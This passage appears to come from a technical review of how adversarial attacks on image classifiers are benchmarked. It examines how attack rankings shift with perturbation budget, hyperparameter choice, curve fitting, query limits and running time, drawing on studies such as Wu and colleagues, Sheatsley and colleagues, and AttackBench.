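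Their results for the ℓ2 forms are just as close. Across seven ensembles of six networks each, momentum had the higher white-box success rate on six ensembles and BIM on one, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 points. The ℓ2 budget was 16√N, where N is the number of values in the image. For a 299 × 299 colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is about 32, more than ten times the current reference budget of 3.0 for ImageNet. Almost any competent white-box attack on an undefended network would succeed at that budget, so the comparison can't separate the two attacks. A comparison on a model that resists attack would be more informative, because the success rates would spread out over a wider range of budgets.

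### What could make these curves cross

Wu and colleagues do not isolate a cause, but one candidate is the difference in ℓ2 length in the two-value example. In the ℓ∞ form of the attacks, a pixel value that keeps reversing direction adds little to the length of the final perturbation. Momentum suppresses such reversals, so its perturbations tend to be longer in ℓ2 at the same ε. An ℓ2 axis alone does not show which update rule produced the curves, because an evaluator can run attacks in their ℓ∞ form and then measure the perturbations in ℓ2.

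Dong, Liao and colleagues found that successive perturbations in the momentum attack were more alike in direction than those in BIM. They suggested that this makes the ℓ2 norm larger, and that the extra length may partly explain why the perturbations transfer. If so, measuring in ℓ2 puts the momentum attack at a disadvantage. To produce the observed crossing, this disadvantage would have to be small on easy images, where momentum's better choice of direction could outweigh it, and larger on hard ones. That is plausible if hard images need more or longer steps, because BIM's pixel values could then reverse more often. The ℓ∞ curves on Inception v3 overlap, which is compatible with this explanation but supports it only weakly, because both curves were near 100% for most of the range.

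In the ℓ2 form, every step has the same length for both attacks, but the total perturbation depends on the steps' directions. With a budget of 1 and two steps of 0.5, the perturbation has length 1 if the steps point in the same direction and 0.71 if they are at right angles. Momentum keeps the direction steadier than BIM does, so it uses more of its budget. This gives momentum an advantage on a plot against the permitted size, whereas a plot against the measured size takes BIM's shorter perturbation into account.

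Old gradients could also push the momentum attack in the wrong direction late in the search. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is positive for five steps and then turns negative with the same magnitude. At μ = 1, the running sum stays positive for four more steps and reaches zero on the fifth, while BIM reverses at once. On an image where the attack has to follow a curved boundary closely, this delay could make the momentum attack miss a small perturbation that BIM finds. This explanation would apply to both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ forms.

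Two experiments could separate these explanations. Running both attacks in both forms, and plotting each run against permitted and measured perturbation size, would show whether the crossing depends on the norm. Lowering μ during the search would show whether old gradients cause it. If neither change removed the crossing, the curve fitting described below would be the next thing to check.

### One setting for each attack, or the best at each budget

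The second source of contradiction that Wu and colleagues describe is the choice of hyperparameters, such as the step size and the number of steps, which an evaluator sets before running an attack. The best values can change with the budget, so an evaluator can either keep one setting for the whole curve or choose the best one at each budget, and this choice can change the ranking. In the following example, attack U has two settings and attack V has one.

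| | Success at a small budget | Success at a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| U, first setting | 60% | 80% |
| U, second setting | 40% | 95% |
| V | 55% | 90% |
| U, best setting at each budget | 60% | 95% |

With its first setting, U leads at the small budget and trails at the large one. With its second setting, the ranking reverses at both budgets. When the evaluator picks the best setting at each budget, U leads at both. All of these rankings correctly describe the same measurements.

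Attackers adjust their settings to the budget. In 2017 Dong, Liao and colleagues won a competition for targeted attacks whose organisers specified a perturbation size between 4 and 16 for each image. Their entry attacked two networks at once for 40 steps when the size was below 8, and five networks for 20 steps when it was larger. They did not report how much this switch helped, but evaluating either configuration alone across the full range would have misrepresented the entry.

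Choosing the best setting at each budget also raises a problem for the crossing between BIM and momentum. Momentum with μ = 0 is BIM, so if the search for momentum includes μ = 0 with every step size and number of steps tried for BIM, its best result is at least as good as BIM's at every budget. The best results of the two attacks can therefore cross only if the search leaves out some of those settings, or if something other than the attacks, such as curve fitting, produces the crossing. So the crossing depends partly on which values of μ count as "momentum", and an attacker who is free to choose μ could avoid it by setting μ to 0 at the budgets where BIM does better.

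### Piece-wise Sampling Curving

Wu and colleagues propose a procedure called Piece-wise Sampling Curving to resolve both contradictions. The evaluator chooses a range of perturbation sizes, divides it into r parts, runs each attack with various settings, and keeps only its best result in each part. The evaluator then fits a polynomial of order d to each attack's r results and computes the area under the curve.

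This addresses the problem of a single budget, and an attack is no longer penalised because one setting was wrong for part of the range. Dividing the range into parts introduces a smaller distortion. If a part covers sizes from 2 to 4, one attack's best result may come from size 3.9 and the other's from size 2.5. Treating both as results for the same size favours the first attack. Narrower parts reduce this error but require more runs. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with a small r and increasing it until the curve fits well.

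The polynomial is harder to defend because success rates have to stay between 0% and 100%, and a polynomial can go outside that range. Wu and colleagues saw this happen with fitted curves of order below 5, so they made 5 the default. They also offered straight lines between the points, and recommended them when r is 5 or less. The order has to be smaller than r, so the default requires r to be at least 6. The next table tests r = 6 with invented results for two attacks.

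| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack P | 0% | 20% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack Q | 0% | 40% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A polynomial of order 5 passes exactly through all six points for P, but between them it gives success rates of −19% at size 1.5 and 104% at size 3.5. The default order therefore may not prevent the problem it was chosen to avoid. The fit can also reverse the ranking. The areas below are divided by the width of the range, so they are average success rates.

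| Curve | P | Q | Stronger by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 73.0% | 72.4% | P |
| Polynomial of order 5 | 71.7% | 72.9% | Q |

P's lead with straight lines is narrow, and a polynomial would not overturn a wide one. But evaluators most need a summary number when the curves cross and the areas are close. A polynomial is particularly risky when the crossing is near 100%, because the true curves are almost flat there and a ripple of one or two points can change which is higher. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the best order is hard to determine and that users have to try several, so even a careful author could settle on the order that favours a new attack. Curves built directly from attack distances need no fit, so they avoid this problem. When only separate runs are available, straight lines at least stay between the measured values.

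Any comparison by area still depends on the range of perturbation budgets chosen. A range that begins beyond the point where the BIM and momentum curves cross favours BIM. A range that begins at zero favours momentum, unless it extends so far that BIM's small lead after the crossing adds up to more than momentum's earlier lead.

Keeping only the best results also favours the attack tested with more settings, because trying another setting can raise an attack's curve but never lower it. Suppose an evaluator tries five step sizes and three numbers of steps in each of ten parts. BIM needs 150 runs. If the evaluator also tries five values of μ, the momentum attack needs 750 runs and so gets five times as many chances to improve. Limiting each attack to 150 runs would equalise the effort but force a coarser search over the settings the two attacks share. Neither rule is obviously fairer, so the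 comparison is incomplete without the number of settings tried for each attack.

Wu and colleagues published a toolkit with stored results for earlier attacks, so researchers proposing a new attack need to run only their own. This saves a great deal of computation, but the older curves stay fixed while researchers can keep tuning the new attack until it passes them. Automatic tuning could make the effort more equal if every attack received the same search. Mura et al. (2024) automated the hyperparameter search in HO-FMN, a version of a minimum-norm attack, but tuning one attack does not improve its competitors.

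An evaluator can combine the same runs into a stronger attack than the best single setting at each budget. If one setting breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, each succeeds on 50%, but trying both on every image succeeds on 100%. An evaluator who keeps only the best setting's success rate at each budget misses this gain. An attack frontier includes it by keeping the smallest distance for each image.

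### Accuracy–perturbation curves

Šircelj and Skočaj (2020) had proposed a similar approach a year earlier in *Accuracy-Perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*. They objected to comparing attacks that produce perturbations of different sizes, since larger perturbations are more likely to succeed, so they ran each attack with different hyperparameters and plotted the classifier's accuracy against perturbation size. They tested FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Auto-PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to convolutional networks.

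Varying the hyperparameters produces a scatter of points instead of a single curve. Šircelj and Skočaj enclose the scatter between a lower and an upper boundary and treat the lower one as the worst case for the classifier. The lower boundary corresponds to the best result that Wu and colleagues take from each part, since the lowest accuracy is the highest success rate. The gap between the boundaries shows how heavily the attack depends on its settings, and when it is wide, a comparison that uses one setting per attack deserves little trust. Piece-wise Sampling Curving loses this evidence because it discards the weaker results.

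They used the curves mainly to compare classifiers, for instance showing that training a network on BIM's perturbations made it more robust. They also argued that evaluations concentrate too much on 100% error rates, when an error rate of 50% is already a serious problem in practice. By that standard, momentum's lead before the crossing matters more than BIM's lead among the last few images. BIM's lead would matter more to an evaluator who wants to know whether any image withstands attack.

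The curve has since become a standard way to describe robustness. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) lists it as an extension of accuracy at one budget, and Scionis and colleagues argue that it should be the main evaluation tool.

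## Transfer attacks ranked by median distance and by success at 8/255

A transfer attack computes perturbations on one model, the substitute, and uses them against another model that the attacker cannot inspect. In 2019 Dong and colleagues compared four transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, reporting the median ℓ∞ distance and the robust accuracy at 8/255 for each. For most of the models they tested, at least one pair of attacks ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

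### The diverse-inputs attack

The four attacks are FGSM, BIM, momentum and the diverse-inputs method (DIM). Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced DIM in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). They argued that iterative attacks overfit the substitute, meaning that the perturbation exploits details that other models do not share. FGSM's single step, by contrast, fits even the substitute poorly.

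Their remedy borrows from data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images. At each step, with probability p, DIM resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions before computing the gradient. Otherwise, it leaves the image unaltered. DIM then uses the momentum update with L(T(xₜ), y) in place of L(xₜ, y), where T(xₜ) is the resulting image.

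The gradient is still with respect to xₜ, so the step changes the original image and not the resized copy. At p = 0 the attack is identical to momentum. Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5 and tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with ε = 15 on the scale from 0 to 255. These are the success rates of perturbations computed on Inception v3:

| Attack | On Inception v3 (the substitute) | On Inception v4 |
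|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| DIM | 99.9% | 63.9% |

The three iterative attacks tie on the substitute, but their success rates on Inception v4 range from 14.8% to 63.9%. At this one budget, DIM is by far the best transfer attack.

### Two numbers for each attack

Dong and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and eight models. The models were an undefended ResNet-56; three networks trained to resist attack (PGD-AT, TRADES and DeepDefense); one trained for provable robustness (Convex); one that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it; one that averages its predictions over random noise (RSE); and ADP, an ensemble of three networks trained to make diverse predictions.

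Attacks on TRADES used PGD-AT as the substitute model, and attacks on the other seven models used TRADES. These two were chosen as substitutes because perturbations computed on the less robust models rarely transferred to them. The iterative attacks took ten steps at each budget. The DIM implementation shrank the image to between 90% and 100% of its width, then padded it back to full size.

| Attack | ResNet-56, median distance | ResNet-56, accuracy at 8/255 | ADP, median distance | ADP, accuracy at 8/255 |
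|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.067 | 72.9% | 0.066 | 73.4% |
| BIM | 0.049 | 70.3% | 0.048 | 71.4% |
| Momentum | 0.052 | 71.5% | 0.050 | 70.4% |
| DIM | 0.052 | 73.3% | 0.051 | 73.4% |

Against ResNet-56, FGSM looks stronger than DIM at 8/255 because it leaves a lower accuracy, but DIM looks much stronger by median distance (0.052, versus 0.067 for FGSM). BIM ranks first by both measures, so the rankings differ only below it. Against ADP, the rankings differ even in first place, with momentum the strongest attack at 8/255 and BIM having the smallest median distance.

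Six of the eight models have one such reversal each:

| Model | Ahead at 8/255 | Lead in accuracy | Ahead by median | Lead in median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | FGSM | 0.4 points | DIM | 0.015 |
| PGD-AT | DIM | 0.2 points | BIM | 0.001 |
| DeepDefense | DIM | 0.6 points | Momentum | 0.002 |
| Convex | Momentum | 0.1 points | BIM | 0.001 |
| RSE | Momentum | 0.2 points | BIM | 0.002 |
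| ADP | Momentum | 1.0 points | BIM | 0.002 |

Four attacks make six pairs, so there are 48 comparisons over the eight models. The two measures agree in 34, at least one of them shows a tie in eight, and they contradict each other in six. They never contradict each other for the four white-box attacks in the benchmark (FGSM, BIM, momentum and DeepFool). White-box attacks differ more in strength on most of these models, and a clearly stronger attack usually ranks higher on both measures.

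Dong and colleagues concluded that momentum and DIM do not improve on BIM on CIFAR-10, although both transferred better than BIM in their ImageNet experiments. They suggested that BIM overfits more on ImageNet because the images are larger. But they also used different substitutes, an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, so either the image size or the substitute could be responsible. DIM did beat BIM by both measures on CIFAR-10 against TRADES, the one model they attacked from a different substitute.

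### Locating the crossings

The median distance and the success rate at 8/255 are enough to show that the robustness curves cross, provided that both measures come from the same attack distances. At 8/255, or about 0.031, FGSM leaves 72.9% of the images correctly classified and DIM leaves 73.3%, so FGSM's curve is lower. DIM's curve falls to 50% at 0.052, while FGSM's does not reach 50% until 0.067, so DIM's is lower at 0.052. The curves must therefore cross between 0.031 and 0.052. By the same argument, the curves for momentum and BIM against ADP cross between 0.031 and 0.048.

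The first crossing lies between two conventional budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. An evaluator who used 8/255 would rank FGSM first. Many transfer studies on ImageNet use 16/255, or about 0.063. At that budget, DIM would have broken more than half of the CIFAR-10 images and FGSM fewer than half, so DIM would rank first.

FGSM leads DIM by 0.4 points at 8/255, while DIM's lead at 0.052 is probably about ten points. If accuracy under FGSM fell in a straight line from 72.9% at 8/255 to 50% at 0.067, it would be about 60% at 0.052, compared with 50% under DIM. Straight lines for both attacks would also cross at about 0.032, barely above 8/255. These are rough estimates because the real curves may not be straight.

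### How firm the crossings are

Dong and colleagues pointed out reversals between defences but did not discuss these ones between attacks, so the crossings are an inference from their table. The inference assumes that an attack's median distance and its success rate at 8/255 come from the same set of distances, which holds if both were computed from the image-by-image search for the smallest working ε behind their curves. The code released with the paper, thu-ml's *ARES*, has a command that runs this kind of search and saves the results to a file.

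They could also have measured the accuracies in separate runs at 8/255, since they used that fixed budget to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps. The crossing would then not necessarily follow. DIM draws new random sizes on every run, so it might fail on an image in one run at 8/255 but succeed in a search that runs the attack several times. FGSM can succeed at a small budget but overshoot at 8/255. Either effect could shift an accuracy by a few tenths of a point, which is the gap between the two attacks.

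The published figures are at least consistent with shared distances. If the distances are shared, the median should be below 8/255 exactly when the accuracy is below 50%. This holds for all 88 attack-model pairs in the table, including close cases such as white-box momentum against PGD-AT, with a median of 0.032 and an accuracy of 50.9%. Separate runs would probably pass this test too, because few entries are close to 50%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues), the 2020 conference version, gives the same figures.

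Sampling error is a more serious problem for the comparison between FGSM and DIM. A gap of 0.4 points is about 40 images out of 10,000. The standard error of a single accuracy near 73% is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 10,000), or about 0.44 points, so the gap is roughly one standard error. But both attacks were tested on the same images, so the significance of the gap depends on how often one succeeded where the other failed. A net difference of 40 would be hard to explain by chance if this happened on 200 images, but unremarkable if it happened on 2,000. The table does not include these paired outcomes.

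On a cautious reading, FGSM and DIM are tied at 8/255 and DIM is well ahead at 0.052. The ranking then no longer reverses, but using one budget is still a problem, because a study at 8/255 alone would miss a difference of around ten points.

The reversal against ADP has firmer support at 8/255, where momentum leads by about 100 images, or a little over two standard errors of a single accuracy. However, this is the largest accuracy gap among the six reversals, and the largest of several noisy gaps tends to exaggerate the true difference. BIM's lead at a budget of 0.048 is small, about two points by the straight-line estimate. The other four reversals have accuracy gaps of 0.1 to 0.6 points and median gaps of 0.001 or 0.002, and none of them would be convincing alone.

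In three of the six reversals, the momentum attack succeeds on more images than BIM at 8/255, but BIM has the smaller median distance. Wu and colleagues found a crossing in the same direction in ℓ2. However, two of the momentum attack's three leads at 8/255 are only 10 and 20 images, and BIM did better on both measures against ResNet-56.

### Budgets at which attacks tie

A single budget can also fail to rank attacks because they all succeed. The undefended ResNet-56 has almost no resistance to white-box attacks:

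| White-box attack on ResNet-56 | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.005 | 21.6% |
| BIM | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| Momentum | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.003 | 0.0% |

At 8/255, BIM, momentum and DeepFool all reduce the accuracy to zero. The results are saturated because this budget is more than ten times the median distances, so any differences between the three attacks lie at much smaller budgets. On PGD-AT, the same budget separates them, with remaining accuracies of 48.3%, 50.9% and 56.5% respectively.

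BIM has a slightly smaller median distance on ResNet-56, 0.002 versus 0.003, but the difference has little practical meaning. Both distances are smaller than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who has to save the altered image would need to round the perturbations, which could erase BIM's advantage. Against DeepDefense, all four white-box attacks have a median of 0.001, and neither the median nor the success rate at 8/255 separates BIM from momentum or DeepFool.

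A budget can also be too small to show the difference between two attacks. NES and SPSA are black-box attacks that estimate the gradient by querying the model with random changes to the image. Against RSE, whose predictions are random, they reduce accuracy from 86.1% on clean images to 79.7% and 78.7% at 8/255, so they seem almost equally weak. Their median distances are 0.293 and 0.208, which means NES needs a budget about 40% larger to succeed on half of the images. Both distances are far beyond what most image studies allow, so an evaluator who only cares about small perturbations can reasonably treat the attacks as equal.

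### Transfer benchmarks since 2025

Later work on transfer attacks has continued to rely on success rates. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey, describes transferability as measured by success rate or loss of performance on the target model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) expanded the range of targets, running nine attacks on 181 models. Testing many models shows whether a ranking holds across them, but checking whether it also holds across perturbation budgets requires testing at several budgets.

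Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, covering more than 100 attacks, in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. To correct unfair comparisons, they ran every attack under the same conditions: 1,000 ImageNet-style images, usually ResNet-50 as the substitute, and one ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones that could have served as baselines. The success rates are comparable at 16/255, but the results don't show whether the order would be the same at 8/255.

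Their averages cover 13 models and defences, including the substitute itself. The last column below recalculates each average without the substitute.

| Attack | Success on the substitute | Average of all 13 | Average without the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DIM | 98.7% | 49.6% | 45.6% |

The three iterative attacks perform almost equally well on the substitute, so it adds about the same amount to each of their averages but much less to FGSM's. Leaving out the substitute therefore widens FGSM's lead over BIM from 2.6 to 7.0 points, and the wider gap is a better measure of how the two attacks transfer.

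FGSM beats BIM here, whereas BIM beat FGSM by both measures on all eight CIFAR-10 models. The budget is twice as large, but the images, substitute and targets also differ, so these results don't show that the budget caused the reversal. Showing that would require runs at several budgets on the same models.

The strongest recent attacks are also beginning to saturate at 16/255. Wang and colleagues report that two attacks, OPS and DeCoWA, have success rates of 98.8% and 98.7% against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, a difference of one image in 1,000. The same attacks reach 90.6% and 59.8% against a vision transformer, a newer type of network. A smaller budget might separate them on VGG-16 as well.

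## Attack rankings when computation is also limited

An attack's success rate depends on how much computation it is allowed as well as on the perturbation budget, and changing either limit can reverse a ranking. In the CIFAR-10 transfer comparison, for example, Dong and colleagues gave each iterative attack ten steps at every perturbation budget, and longer runs might have changed the order.

If d(x, q) is the attack distance for input x after q queries, the success rate is the share of inputs with d(x, q) ≤ ε.

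Suppose a fast attack finds distances of 2, 3, 4 and 9 on four images within 100 queries and never improves on them. A slow attack starts with larger perturbations but keeps shrinking them.

| Queries per image | Slow attack's distances | Success at ε = 2 (fast, slow) | Success at ε = 4 (fast, slow) | Success at ε = 8 (fast, slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6, 7, 8, 8 | 25%, 0% | 75%, 0% | 75%, 100% |
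| 1,000 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 25%, 0% | 75%, 100% | 75%, 100% |
| 10,000 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 25%, 75% | 75%, 100% | 75%, 100% |

At ε = 4, the fast attack leads after 100 queries and the slow one after 1,000. At ε = 2, the slow attack needs more than 1,000 queries to take the lead, and at ε = 8 it is ahead after 100. With 10,000 queries, the slow attack dominates, so the success curves no longer cross. Plotting success against ε at only one query limit is therefore not enough to rank the attacks.

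Some real attacks stop improving early. Scionis and colleagues divided a query budget among several attacks, and their procedure gave some of them only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because further queries rarely led to a smaller perturbation.

### Accuracy against iterations or queries

Dong and colleagues drew a second curve for each attack, plotting accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed ε. They used it to show how efficient an attack is and how long a model resists it. If an attack takes 100 iterations to break one model and 10 to break another, the first model is more resistant, even if the accuracy of both ends at zero. The curve can also distinguish between attacks that all reach 100% success at the chosen ε.

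The shape of the curve depends partly on how many queries an attack needs for each step. The black-box attacks NES and SPSA estimated the gradient from 100 random directions, using two queries for each, so every step took 200 queries. They could therefore take 100 steps within the limit of 20,000 queries. With fewer than 200 queries, neither attack could have completed a step, but an attack that tries one change at a time could already have fooled the model on some images.

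*Strength in Numbers* (2018) contains an early example of a ranking that depends on the number of iterations. In its tests on an ensemble of four networks, attacking their average loss was slightly stronger than attacking a randomly selected network, but only with enough iterations. The gain from further iterations levelled off after about 100.

### Black-box attacks with a limited number of queries

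Query limits matter most for black-box attacks, because the model's owner can restrict or charge for access. Wu and colleagues pointed out that evaluating these attacks involves three measurements: success rate, perturbation size and number of queries. They fixed one of the three so that they could compare attacks on a two-dimensional plot.

Score-based attacks have access to the probabilities the model assigns to each class. Wu and colleagues fixed the ℓ2 distance at 3 ± 0.1 and plotted the success rates of these attacks against the number of queries. The curves crossed, so which attack had the higher success rate depended on the query limit.

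Decision-based attacks see only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts with a perturbation so large that the model already misclassifies the image, then uses further queries to shrink it while keeping the label wrong. Its success rate is close to 100% from the start. Wu and colleagues therefore fixed success at 99.5 ± 0.5% and plotted distance from the original image against the number of queries. These curves also crossed, and the researchers found it hard to say which attack was best.

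The tolerance on the fixed distance could affect a close comparison, because 3 ± 0.1 lets one attack use perturbations of length 3.1 while another uses 2.9, a difference of about 7%. The crossing between score-based attacks could also move or disappear at another distance, just as the crossing in the example above depends on ε.

Wu and colleagues also applied their Piece-wise Sampling Curving to these plots, which requires the evaluator to choose a range of queries. They suggested leaving out any quantity that the attacked system doesn't limit. For instance, if queries are unlimited, success and distance are enough.

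A plain query count can also mislead if some queries should count more than others. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) study this situation in *Rewriting the Budget*. Suppose a service tolerates most queries but may suspend an account after certain ones. One attack needs 900 ordinary queries and 100 risky ones, and another needs 400 ordinary and 200 risky. If all queries count equally, the second attack ranks better (600 against 1,000). If a risky query counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the first ranks better (1,900 against 2,400). By taking such differences into account, Salmani and colleagues improved on existing attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

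### Building 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how computation affects attack rankings. It looked at white-box attacks and measured computation by running time instead of queries. The study split known attacks into six components and recombined them in every possible way.

| Component | Options | Number |
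|---|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, difference of logits ratio, or the correct class's raw score | 4 |
| Saliency map | from JSMA, from DeepFool, or none | 3 |
| Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 3 |
| Random start | on or off | 2 |
| Change of variables | on or off | 2 |
| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, momentum, or FAB's backward steps | 4 |

Combining the options gives 576 attacks. The loss, saliency map and norm form what Sheatsley and colleagues call the surface, which determines the direction that looks best at each point. The saliency map reweights the gradient information to favour the most useful features. The other three components form the traveler, which moves the input. One of them, the change of variables, keeps pixel values in the valid range without clipping.

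PGD, for example, is BIM with the random start switched on. Only eight of the combinations were known attacks: BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, FAB, two forms of Auto-PGD, and JSMA, which changes the most influential feature at each step. The rebuilt versions do not always match the originals. The rebuilt FAB, for instance, lacks the pull towards the original image, so its results here may not apply to the published attack.

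### Adding time to the budget

Sheatsley and colleagues argued that an attack that takes days is useless against a system that works in real time. They also noted that DeepFool and JSMA need gradients for every class at each step, a cost that comparisons largely overlook. They therefore added running time to the perturbation size:

B = ‖δ‖p + θ · T

T is the time needed to produce the perturbation, and θ sets the weight given to that time. They varied θ from 0, the usual comparison that ignores time, to 2 in steps of 0.1. Suppose one attack finds a perturbation of size 0.2 in 0.3 units of time and another finds one of size 0.3 in 0.1 units. The first attack uses less budget at θ = 0 (0.2 against 0.3), the two tie at θ = 0.5, and the second uses less at θ = 1 (0.4 against 0.5).

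A single sum of perturbation size and running time is convenient, but it lets an attack make up for a larger perturbation by running faster. A real attacker may not be able to make that trade, because finding a perturbation faster doesn't make it less visible. Setting a separate limit on each avoids this problem. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), for example, counts an attack as successful only if it stays within both a perturbation budget and a maximum number of queries. Running time also depends on the hardware and the code, although Sheatsley and colleagues reduced this problem by running all the attacks in one framework.

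### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked the attacks on MNIST by the smallest perturbation budget that brought accuracy below 1%. In ℓ2, a new combination came first with a budget of 0.12 on a normalised scale, and Carlini–Wagner came 69th out of 192 with 0.24. DeepFool and FAB ranked lower still because they never brought accuracy below 1%. Yet they made accuracy fall almost vertically at very small budgets and were clearly stronger than Carlini–Wagner over most of the range. A ranking that requires near-total success can place an attack low because of a few images it never breaks.

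To compare attacks over the whole range, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses the results of whichever attack leaves the lowest accuracy at each budget. Its curve is the lower edge of all the accuracy curves plotted together. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and this edge, and a smaller area means a stronger attack. An attack that was the best at every budget would have an area of zero, but none of the 576 attacks did.

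No single tested attack can beat the Pareto Ensemble Attack, but an attack frontier, which uses the best attack for each image, can. Suppose one attack finds adversarial examples at distances of 1 and 3 on two images, and another finds them at 4 and 2. At a budget of 2, the Pareto Ensemble Attack reduces accuracy to 50%, while the frontier reduces it to 0%.

On a given model, ranking attacks by distance from the bound gives the same order as ranking them by the area under their accuracy curves, because the same area is subtracted for every attack. The ranking therefore still depends on the range of budgets, and here also on θ.

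### How the rankings changed

Sheatsley and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 iterations in ten trials on seven data sets: three of images, two of network traffic, one of phishing websites and one of malware. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversals. The effects of time and data set depended on the norm:

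| Norm | Giving more weight to time, on MNIST | Changing the data set, except to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | rankings that count time differ greatly from those that ignore it | rankings stay similar |
| ℓ2 | rankings change gradually | rankings are moderately similar |
| ℓ∞ | rankings hardly change | rankings are most similar between related data sets |

Computation thus mattered a great deal in ℓ0 and very little in ℓ∞, where the attacks that did well at θ = 0 also did well at θ = 2. An evaluator therefore cannot assume in advance whether a time limit will reverse a ranking. Rankings also differed between norms, most of all between ℓ0 and ℓ∞.

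CIFAR-10 was the exception among the data sets, because in every norm its attack rankings had little in common with those on the other six. Sheatsley and colleagues attributed this to CIFAR-10's 3,072 features, compared with 784 for the data sets with the next highest count, but they did not test this. In ℓ∞, by contrast, rankings carried over almost perfectly from MNIST to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and between the two sets of network traffic.

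The clearest numerical result comes from comparing an ordinary MNIST model with an adversarially trained one in ℓ2, ignoring time. The ten strongest attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Unrelated rankings would give a median near 288, so these attacks did worse than a random selection would have. This single example was chosen to illustrate a large effect, but it shows how poorly an attack ranking on an undefended model can carry over to a defended one.

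Some of the changes can be traced to individual components. Attacks with no saliency map beat those using DeepFool's in 30% of paired comparisons on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 74% on robust ones. Cross-entropy beat the difference of logits ratio in 51% of comparisons on the ordinary models and 96% on the robust ones, possibly because adversarial training had also used cross-entropy. Most components were less sensitive to the type of model. Of 1,690 comparisons between components under particular conditions, 334 changed by 10 percentage points or more on robust models.

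### Query limits in recent comparisons

Recent black-box studies show how much a query limit can change an attack's measured success rate. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker uses queries to train a substitute model and then transfers perturbations from it. Raising the limit from 10,000 to 200,000 queries increased the success rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time at both limits would rank well above this one at the lower limit and below it at the higher one. *GreedyPixel* (2025) found that the limit matters especially for difficult images, so a low limit mainly tests how quickly attacks succeed on easy ones.

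More computation does not always improve an attack enough to change a conclusion. *RobustBlack* (2024) kept ε at 4/255 and gave two black-box attacks, BASES and TREMBA, four times their usual computation against an adversarially trained network. Both still succeeded less often than they did against an ordinary network with their usual computation.

Scionis and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a ranking can depend on the query limit. They compared AutoAttack with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks on 13 defended models. For ℓ1 perturbations, their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight models with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000.

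## AttackBench's ranking of attack implementations

AttackBench gives every attack the same query limit and summarises each attack's whole robustness curve in one score. Cinà and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. It ranks each implementation separately because software libraries often have their own versions of the same attack. Two versions of one attack sometimes differ by about 60 points on a 100-point scale.

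### What the benchmark runs

The benchmark covers 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries (FoolBox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and from code released by the attacks' inventors. The paper's total of 102 implementations is the sum of 6 in ℓ0, 21 in ℓ1, 42 in ℓ2 and 33 in ℓ∞, so code that supports several norms counts once for each.

All 102 implementations ran against five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of them also ran against four ImageNet networks. That makes 510 plus 140 experiments, or 650 in total. Cinà and colleagues report 815 and do not explain the difference.

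Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended, one has a certified defence, one is trained to resist unfamiliar attacks, one obfuscates its gradients so that they give an attacker little useful direction, and one is adversarially trained on extra generated images. The ImageNet networks are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a random 5,000 from ImageNet.

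The limit of 2,000 queries per image allows 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass. The benchmark wraps the model in code that counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, which halts progress without crashing the attack. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found, even if the attack returns a worse one. An implementation with the last-point error that Pintor and colleagues found can therefore perform better in AttackBench than for a user who relies on its output.

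For fixed-budget attacks, the doubling and halving search described in the first section finds the distances, starting at 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ2. Attacks run with their default settings. The main exception is Carlini–Wagner, whose usual default of 10,000 steps would exceed the limit.

### The optimality index

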